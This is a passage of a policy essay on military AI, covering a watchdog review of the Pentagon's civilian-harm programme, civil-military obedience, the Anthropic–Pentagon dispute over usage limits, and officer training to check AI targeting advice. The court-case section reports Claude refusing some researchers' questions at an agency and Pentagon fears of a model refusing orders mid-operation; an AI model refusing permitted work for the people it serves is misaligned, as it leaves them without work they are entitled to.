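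American commanders can punish minor offences without a trial. The accused can normally examine the documents the commander intends to rely on. If the commander read a chatbot's summary of the witness statements, fairness requires him to show it to the accused, because it may have left out a sentence that helps her. He should also read the statements themselves, since a commander with one case and a week to decide it isn't under the pressure the colonel faced.

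### The review of the civilian-harm programme

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan for preventing and responding to civilian harm, with 11 objectives, 133 actions and a deadline at the end of September 2025. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published a review of the plan in May. By February 2025 the department had founded a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, hired specialists and started to build a database for recording incidents in a standard way. It had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four, but by the deadline it had fully completed none.

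Some of the delay began before Hegseth took office. The steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, and even then it assigned some actions to "combatant commands" in general. Its tracking tool relied on offices to report their own progress, and an official told the reviewers that the data were incomplete and inaccurate.

In February 2025, the acting head of policy and the Secretary of the Army proposed cutting or abolishing much of the programme. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the Army had already stopped paying for the database and for instructors who trained "red teams" to look for mistakes in plans. The steering committee had also stopped meeting, and many of the specialists had left. One command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025, an official there said.

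The reviewers concluded that the department "may not comply" with the civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* quotes Representative Adam Smith going further, telling the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now". An analysis in Just Security also states that the Pentagon is breaking the law, and reports doubts about the watchdog's political independence after the sudden dismissal of the previous inspector general. The Center's former chief of harm assessments called the review a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026). These critics may be right about the law, but even the review's cautious conclusion is damaging.

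The Pentagon's head of policy replied that reviews were under way and that he saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance with the statutes. The Joint Staff wanted the review to state that the department's components were still meeting their legal duties, but the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Joint Staff had supplied no new evidence for its objections. Both of the review's recommendations were unresolved when the review was published.

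Without the lost database, there is no standard record of civilian deaths, so nobody can tell whether an AI targeting system is associated with more of them or fewer. On the day the review came out, the American commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept points out that the military could have used the database to check such reports. A commander cannot give the public an honest account of what his forces did if his department has stopped funding the means of finding out.

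### When elected leaders and the public interest seem to conflict

Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that, shortly after taking office, Hegseth polled top commanders about cutting the programme. They advised him to keep it, giving the candid advice that a minister is entitled to expect, and he overruled them. People disagree about what they owed him and the public after that.

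The political scientist Peter Feaver argues that civilian leaders have "a right to be wrong". Voters can remove a bad government but not a general, who commands people with weapons. If officers carried out only the lawful policies they thought good for the country, elections would decide much less. An officer may also be mistaken about the public interest, or confuse it with the interest of the armed forces. On this view, an officer should argue in private and obey once the minister has decided.

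Andrew Milburn, a US Marine officer, argued in 2010 that an officer must sometimes disobey even a legal order, if obeying it would do grave harm to the country or the people under her command. Her oath is to the Constitution, not a president, and the public grants professionals discretion so that they will use their judgement. An officer who obeyed every lawful order would also have no grounds to refuse when a government used the law itself to do wrong, as in Toms's example of the Nazi race laws.

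Feaver's position is the safer rule for ordinary policy, since an officer who thinks a war unwise knows less about what voters want than the people they elected. Milburn's exception is hard to confine, because every officer who disobeys will think the harm is grave. But the choice between them is often based on the false assumption that elected leaders all want the same thing. In the case of the civilian-harm programme, Congress, whose members are also elected, had passed a law requiring the Center. On 29 May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal that requirement, which was the proper way to change it. The command that gave up its civilian-harm functions had done so by March, before the Pentagon made that request.

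An officer in that position has options short of disobedience. She can tell her superior that the statute still applies, ask for a written decision and keep doing what the law requires until she gets one. If Defense One and the inspector general are both right, Hegseth's wishes took effect without a formal announcement, so legislators had no stated reasons to question. She can answer truthfully when a congressional committee asks, and American law protects members of the armed forces who report wrongdoing to Congress or to an inspector general. If she can't in conscience carry out a lawful policy, she can ask for another post or resign. Each option leaves the decision with people who answer to voters.

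AI may make such individual refusals less effective. A government that wants to watch millions of its citizens has traditionally needed thousands of people to read their letters and files, and enough of those people might object. With software, it might need only a few dozen. This was one reason an AI company tried to impose its own limit.

### Who sets the limits on a tool

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

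In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and on weapons that kill without human control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department. Three days later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

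The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the people they appoint should decide how the armed forces fight. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department also feared that people might die if a model refused instructions during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

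Anthropic sued in two courts under two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but its actions were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company afterwards. The Pentagon's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.

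On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, under a statute that it read as not requiring bad intent. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential Pentagon operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the company had since resolved the refusals. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also found that the ban resulted from Anthropic's rejection of a contract term and was unconnected to its public advocacy. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this statute, too, required malicious intent. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports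 that at the hearing in May she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former security officials supported the request, writing that the decision had come first, "with rationales supplied after the fact" (quoted in MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the full court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).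 The California injunction still blocks the ban under the other statute.

Neither ruling settles who should set limits on military AI. Anthropic's two restrictions also raise different questions. The restriction on autonomous killing is largely a claim about reliability, like a manufacturer's statement of how much weight an aircraft can carry. The maker knows things about the product that a commander does not, and Anthropic's refusal is more credible because it had a commercial reason to allow the use. But it also had a reputation for caution to protect, so an officer should treat its refusal as evidence to test rather than as proof. If her superiors overrule such a warning, they take on the responsibility that the maker declined.

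The restriction on surveillance is mainly a judgement about how a government should treat its citizens. The Pentagon has a good argument that a company's chief executive should not make the final decision, because citizens can't vote him out. But that is an argument for Congress to set the limit. "Any lawful use" gives little protection where the law is out of date. Until Congress acts, a company that refuses to sell its product for a purpose it thinks wrong is using a freedom that even Thayer grants it.

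The four-page memorandum shows why officers who buy software benefit from recording the risk, the alternatives and their reasons before they choose or exclude a supplier. A court can then review the reasons for the decision rather than a justification written afterwards. Changing suppliers may still leave officers with a model that refuses or fails unexpectedly, since the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

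A commander who depends on one model can also lose it at short notice. Gupta relays an estimate by Pentagon users that recertifying systems without Claude could take 12 to 18 months. The estimate is second-hand and comes from people who wanted to keep the tool, but the Pentagon had given itself until 30 September, about seven months after the ban. A commander can't decide the dispute, but she can find out which tasks her staff couldn't do without the model and have them practise those tasks unaided.

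## Training officers and writing a professional code

Kuennen argued in 2023 that the Pentagon was neglecting the officers who most needed to learn about responsible AI. It was focusing mainly on senior leaders, product managers and developers rather than the officers who would command units that use AI, whom he holds responsible for the results. For most of the force, the department's 2020 education strategy aimed at "understanding the ethical issues related to AI and adhering to all relevant regulations". An officer could meet that aim and still approve an AI system's output without questioning it.

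### Kuennen's methods

This can happen because, in the model Kuennen takes from James Rest, an officer needs sensitivity, motivation and character as well as judgement. Without sensitivity, she does not notice that anything needs checking. Without motivation, she sees the doubt but cares more about clearing the queue by dawn. Without character in Rest's sense, she wants to stop the strike but gives way when a general rings to ask what is taking so long. Kuennen's three methods are meant to develop these qualities alongside technical knowledge.

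Kuennen recommends open-ended discussion, such as the argument in El Paso about who was to blame for the civilian deaths. He cites 2008 research by Soter and others, which found that the most productive classroom discussions are structured and focused, put open questions to students and let them speak at length. An officer who has to defend her answer to people who disagree is more likely to treat the problem as her own than one who clicks through slides, a format Kuennen calls inadequate. But the research covered discussions of texts. It gives good advice on running a seminar but doesn't show that seminars make people more responsible.

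Discussion alone does not give officers the habit of checking AI recommendations, so Kuennen also wants them to practise with AI tools. He follows the philosopher Don Howard, who wrote that training should "begin with drill, grow with practice, and be nurtured by example". Trainees could start by talking through a hypothetical case. Later, large exercises could include AI failures that confront commanders with moral problems during an operation. These exercises are probably the most valuable part of the programme, because an officer who has once missed a bad recommendation knows how convincing one can look. The example set by senior officers matters too, since a lieutenant who watches a colonel approve recommendations without checking them will learn to do the same.

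Kuennen's last method is the regular "moral reminder". Armed forces already use oaths, statements of values and refresher courses, and he cites work for the Oxford Character Project suggesting that people act more consistently with their principles when periodically reminded of them. He suggests that the AI system itself might prompt its users. These prompts would need careful timing, because users will click through a prompt without thinking if it appears 300 times a day.

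Reminders also fit awkwardly with current American policy. Military Times' *What troops need to know about Hegseth's new memos for the force* (2025) reports that Hegseth ordered cuts in yearly mandatory training and favoured letting people skip refresher courses by passing a test. Passing a test is a good reason to skip a refresher on technical facts, but not a moral reminder, which is meant to bring to mind something the officer already knows. The article does not name ethics or AI training among the cuts, and the services may leave both alone.

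### What armed forces teach now

The Marine Corps requires Marines of every rank to take a 45-minute online course on AI by 31 December 2026, according to Military Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026). Experts explain basic concepts, practical uses and responsible use in a series of interviews. The course aims to build awareness rather than technical skill, and the Corps is preparing intermediate and advanced courses. Forty-five minutes may be enough for a clerk who drafts leave rosters, but not for an officer who approves strikes, and even the course for Maven operators lasts only eight hours.

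The Pentagon has made its GenAI.mil platform mandatory and placed technical experts in operational units, as Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. An expert working alongside officers can presumably teach them more about a tool's mistakes than a video can. But the GenAI.mil task force exists to speed up the adoption of AI, so its experts may have less reason to teach people when not to use it.

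The US Space Force has tried a different approach. *Character in the Age of AI* (Suh and Warf, 2025) describes a September 2024 event at which about 120 operators took a condensed course on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. The course taught them to observe how they draw conclusions and how their perceptions can mislead them, which could help against automation bias. Suh and Warf want every member of the Space Force to be trained in AI ethics, but they report no results showing that the course changed anyone's decisions.

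Staff colleges have more time. The US Army's Command and General Staff College brings AI and data analytics into small-group seminars and warfighting exercises, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). This is close to what Kuennen recommends, but on 9 November 2026 Hegseth ordered an overhaul of the schools for mid-career and senior officers, including colleges like this one. ExecutiveGov's *Pete Hegseth Orders Professional Military Education Reforms* reports that the Pentagon will set common AI competencies for graduates of the senior colleges. Officers will also have to complete a new non-resident course, covering "algorithmic warfare" among other subjects, before attending a senior college in residence.

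The overhaul changes how the schools assess officers. The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, reports in *Hegseth orders military education overhaul targeting ‘ideological distractions’* that from the 2027–28 academic year most of a student's grade must come from individually assessed exercises, written work and examinations. Seminar participation will count for less. By the following year, each school must also have a standard wargame or comprehensive examination that counts substantially toward students' grades and class standing.

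Parts of this would suit Kuennen well. Individual assessment makes it harder for an officer to rely on talkative classmates, and the schools must use case studies of ethical as well as operational failures. They must also base ethics teaching on the Constitution, civil-military relations and officers' legal duties, which fits the idea of the officer as a public servant. But according to Bloomberg's *Hegseth Orders Senior Military Schools to Focus on ‘Victory’*, Hegseth told the Naval War College that ethics, like logistics and diplomacy, is "in service of victory". Kuennen thinks officers must defend society in a way that fits its values, which sometimes means giving up an advantage.

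Students will learn from wargames what their school values. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* warns that simulations that reward victory and ignore harm to civilians can make leaders less sensitive to that harm. A wargame that affects an officer's career should therefore deduct points for civilian deaths and for AI recommendations that nobody checked.

Officers may also meet fewer civilian critics. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has ended its officers' graduate fellowships at Harvard from 2026–27 and many of those at other universities.

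AI systems change faster than most courses. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, reports a proposal from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, for "stackable" certificates that build up officers' skills over time. Such certificates would suit officers who use a new version of a system every few months, provided that each certificate lapses when the system it covers changes.

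Britain's Ministry of Defence has a set of ethics materials for discussion. One of them, *What makes the military a profession*, asks what the core elements of military professionalism are and what makes the state worth defending. Its suggested answers include the duty to refuse unlawful orders and the idea that the oath to the Crown is a promise to serve the state rather than a particular monarch or government. Young officers could debate these questions in a seminar, but the ministry's science laboratory helped to produce the materials for teams that develop AI, and a disclaimer states that they are not designed for use outside that context.

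### Evidence that training changes conduct

One of the larger assessments of military ethics training comes from the Iraq war. In the winter of 2007–08, leaders in an American infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers showed their troops film clips and discussed with them how to treat civilians. In a 2011 paper in The Lancet, Christopher Warner and colleagues compared anonymous surveys of 397 soldiers before the training and 421 soldiers three months after it. The share who reported damaging or destroying private property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent.

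These are large changes, and the method resembles the discussion that Kuennen recommends. But the study had no untrained group for comparison. Warner and colleagues found that the amount and intensity of combat best predicted misconduct, so any change in the fighting could explain part of the improvement. Soldiers who had just taken the course also knew which answers their leaders hoped for. And they dealt with civilians face to face, whereas an officer at a screen may not know that civilians are present.

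Other evidence suggests that people check machines more carefully after seeing them fail. In a 2008 laboratory experiment, Elin Bahner and colleagues gave 24 people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated process-control system. Those who had experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly, though some over-reliance remained. The sample was small and the experiment did not reproduce combat conditions, but the result fits Shaw and Nave's finding that payment and immediate feedback made people somewhat less likely to be misled by a chatbot. At West Point, by contrast, knowing more about AI did not detectably protect people from wrong advice. There is therefore slightly better evidence for giving people practice with errors than for lecturing them about errors.

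None of this shows that character training improves officers' use of AI, and Kuennen cites no trial that tested it. A staff college could run one fairly cheaply. It would randomly assign some classes to discussions and exercises with faulty AI recommendations, and the rest to the same number of hours of ordinary AI instruction. Three months later, both groups would work through a long exercise containing mistakes they had not been warned about. If the first group caught no more of them than the second, the college should spend those hours on something else.

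### When software teaches ethics

AI could provide much of the practice that officers need, but it may also teach them bad habits. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* describes a semester of teaching with "Major Plato", a simulation that officer cadets used in an ethics course at Hungary's Ludovika University of Public Service. A cadet makes a decision, a language model responds with consequences or counter-arguments, and the cadet decides again. The cadet also has a simulated staff, whose members sometimes only appear to help.

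Cadets often gave the system the answers it seemed to reward. They used words such as "proportionality" and "necessity" where they did not apply, echoed the wording of the instructions, or repeatedly made safe choices that were unrealistic in a military operation. Their answers looked right, but their reasoning proved weak when an instructor discussed the decisions with them afterwards. The article calls this *simulated virtue*. Some cadets also sent in machines to protect their own side as if this had no drawbacks, even when it increased the danger to civilians.

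A less obvious danger is that the software usually determines which ethical issues come up. In a peacekeeping scenario, it might highlight the difference between civilians and combatants. A cadet who relies on this help may not learn to look for issues the software omits, which would weaken the sensitivity in Rest's model. Human instructors also choose what to discuss, but their choices vary, whereas every academy might use the same software.

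The simulation had benefits too. Some cadets gave fuller reasons as the semester went on, and several referred to the simulation when explaining decisions they made in later field exercises. The evidence consists of decision logs, the cadets' explanations and the instructors' assessments. There was no comparison group, so this evidence cannot show whether the software caused the good habits or the bad ones.

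The article's main recommendation is to grade the discussion afterwards rather than the answers cadets give the software. Cadets should also form a first judgement before they use the system, and note when and why its advice changes their minds. This matters for the American colleges too, where Hegseth wants AI-assisted wargames and oral boards to replace the long written thesis, according to AND Magazine's *Pete Hegseth Address At U.S. Naval War College*. An oral board could expose an officer who cannot explain her decisions, as long as the examiners ask about her reasons instead of just reading out her score.

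### A three-minute exercise

A good exercise contains a mistake that the trainee has just enough time to find. Suppose a decision-support system labels a lorry in a walled yard as a rocket launcher, with a score of 88 per cent, and recommends a strike. Rockets have been hitting a friendly outpost, and more may follow soon. The lieutenant using the system has three minutes to approve the strike, reject it or put it on hold, and every check uses some of that time.

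| Check | Time | What he learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the second most likely label | 10 seconds | Tanker lorry, 9 per cent |
| Ask how old the image is | 20 seconds | Two hours |
| Watch the live video | 60 seconds | People carrying containers are queuing beside the lorry |
| Call the civil-affairs officer | 90 seconds | An aid agency has been handing out water there since morning |
| Ask the legal adviser | 120 seconds | The strike is probably lawful if the lorry is a launcher |

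All five checks would take five minutes, so he has to choose. If he asks about the image and then watches the video, after 80 seconds he will have a good reason to hold the strike, and he can make the call with ten seconds left. If he starts with the legal adviser, he will use two minutes without learning anything about the yard.

The Australian article recommends drills in which soldiers question a recommendation, verify it and override it if necessary. In this drill, the lieutenant should hold the strike, report what he saw and ask others to keep looking for the launcher, because the outpost is still in danger. With 30 seconds left, an instructor playing his colonel calls and demands that he approve the strike. The lieutenant then writes down his reasons before he learns whether he was right.

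The discussion afterwards can follow the order that pilots use. According to *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies* (Hurley, 2026), pilots first check whether they perceived the situation correctly, then whether they reasoned well, and finally whether they acted well. Here, the discussion would cover whether the lieutenant saw the containers, what he made of them and, if he decided to hold, whether he said so when the colonel rang. Rest's model adds a question about motivation. Watching more video will not help a trainee who understood what the queue meant but approved the strike to please his colonel.

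If every recommendation in the course is wrong, trainees will learn to refuse them all. In a set of ten, seven might be right, two might contain errors a trainee can find, and one might contain an error nobody could find in the three minutes allowed. Instructors should count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. A trainee who makes sensible checks and still approves the one with the undetectable error has done nothing wrong, and the class should instead discuss who set the deadline.

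Classroom exercises are still easier than war. Hurley, an F-15 pilot, calls simulators necessary but insufficient, because they can't fully reproduce the faults and surprises of live flying. He criticises a plan, reported to Congress in 2024, to train virtually for collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. He wants crews to practise using the exact authority they will have. For example, if an aircraft loses its target and then finds one again, the pilot may have to confirm that it is the same target before the attack continues. A targeting staff could similarly repeat the lieutenant's exercise on its own equipment at the end of a night shift.

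### What a professional code would contain

*The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* examines four dimensions of the military profession: expertise, ethics and accountability, identity and culture, and self-regulation. It advises the Australian Army to test its existing rules against AI first, partly through wargames, and to write new ones only where it finds a gap. The Army would then train for the new rules and audit them like any other obligation. The table develops these ideas into eight clauses.

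| Dimension | Clause | What it protects | Possible sign of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Officers know how their system tends to fail in present conditions | Technical competence and honesty | An officer cannot name two common errors, or nobody has tested this version |
| Expertise | Staffs regularly practise without AI | Independent judgement | The training record shows no such drill for six months |
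| Ethics and accountability | A person with time and evidence to refuse decides on each attack on people | Practical wisdom | Approvals take less time than opening the evidence would |
| Ethics and accountability | Officers record their own reasons and what they did not check | Truthfulness | The reasons repeat the software's wording, or date from after the result |
| Identity and culture | Anyone may question a recommendation without penalty | Moral courage | People who stop strikes get worse reports than their peers |
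| Identity and culture | Reports name the person who decided | Readiness to take responsibility | A report states that "the system selected" a target and names nobody |
| Self-regulation | Commanders slow the pace or suspend a system when staff cannot check its output | Restraint and humility | The day's targets need more hours of review than the staff has |
| Self-regulation | The force reports errors to those entitled to know | Public accountability | Investigators find a known error missing from the register |

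These signs are reasons to investigate, but they do not prove misconduct. An officer may approve a target in five seconds because she spent an hour on it the day before. An auditor can look for most of these signs in ordinary records, for instance by comparing the number of targets with the number of staff.

The article suggests two principles of its own, and both need careful wording. One is that "Commanders must be able to explain, challenge, and override AI decisions". No commander can explain why a neural network gave a picture a certain score, so the principle should require that she can explain why she relied on the score. The other forbids delegating lethal force to AI without a human decision. Read strictly, it might rule out automatic guns that protect ships from missiles. The article separates defence against objects from attacks on people, as does the third clause in the table.

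A professional code could include a rule on identity and culture, though they may seem too vague for one. The article suggests that soldiers might name autonomous systems, as they do working dogs, because this could help them look after the equipment and work with it. It also warns them not to treat machines as moral subjects. A nickname becomes harmful if an officer tells an inquiry that the machine picked the target.

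American policy would not supply these clauses by itself. According to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), a presidential memorandum of June 2026 makes accountability one of four pillars of AI policy for national security. In Edwards's summary, that pillar protects civil liberties and bans the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. These limits on the government are important, but they do not settle which officer has to explain a wrong strike.

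The article would leave much of the enforcement to the profession's own boards, which would review ethics and audit AI tools. Officers on such a board would understand the work, but their promotions might depend on the people whose decisions they review. The board should include somebody from outside the chain of command, especially for the clause on pace.

### Training under an impossible workload

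Critics can fairly object that training and codes demand time that officers do not have. At the rate of the American campaign against Iran, about 340 targets a day, one officer on an eight-hour shift would have 85 seconds for each. In that time, the lieutenant in the exercise could ask about the image and watch the video, with five seconds left to decide. At 1,000 targets a day he would have 29 seconds, enough to find out that the image was two hours old but not to do anything about it.

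No course can shorten the time it takes to watch the video. Hurley observes that the burden on human operators grows as AI does more to interpret the battlefield and pursue targets. Training could even make things worse for the officer. After a wrong strike, her superiors could point to the course she completed and the code she signed, and more easily blame her for an error she had no time to find.

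The objection defeats any programme aimed only at junior officers. But the exercise also shows how long a proper check takes. Suppose officers catch 80 per cent of the discoverable errors in three minutes and 30 per cent in half a minute. A general who orders half-minute reviews then knows that officers will miss roughly 70 per cent of those errors, and an inquiry can ask him why he accepted that. Reviewing 1,000 targets for three minutes each would take 50 hours, or one shift for seven officers, which a large headquarters could probably staff.

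Hurley similarly advises planners to keep control of decisions whose effects go beyond a single engagement, such as how much risk to accept, and to tell crews exactly what an AI system may do. This would relieve pilots of choices they have no time to make. The pace of targeting is also a decision of this kind, and the code should require the commander who sets it to sign for it.

When the enemy sets the pace, such as during a rocket attack on an outpost, a commander may be right to accept a quicker, less reliable check, and the code should allow for that. It should be much less tolerant when a force chooses the time of its own attack and has had weeks to prepare the target list. The staff then has time to check every building before the first day, so a commander cannot use lack of time to excuse unfinished checks.
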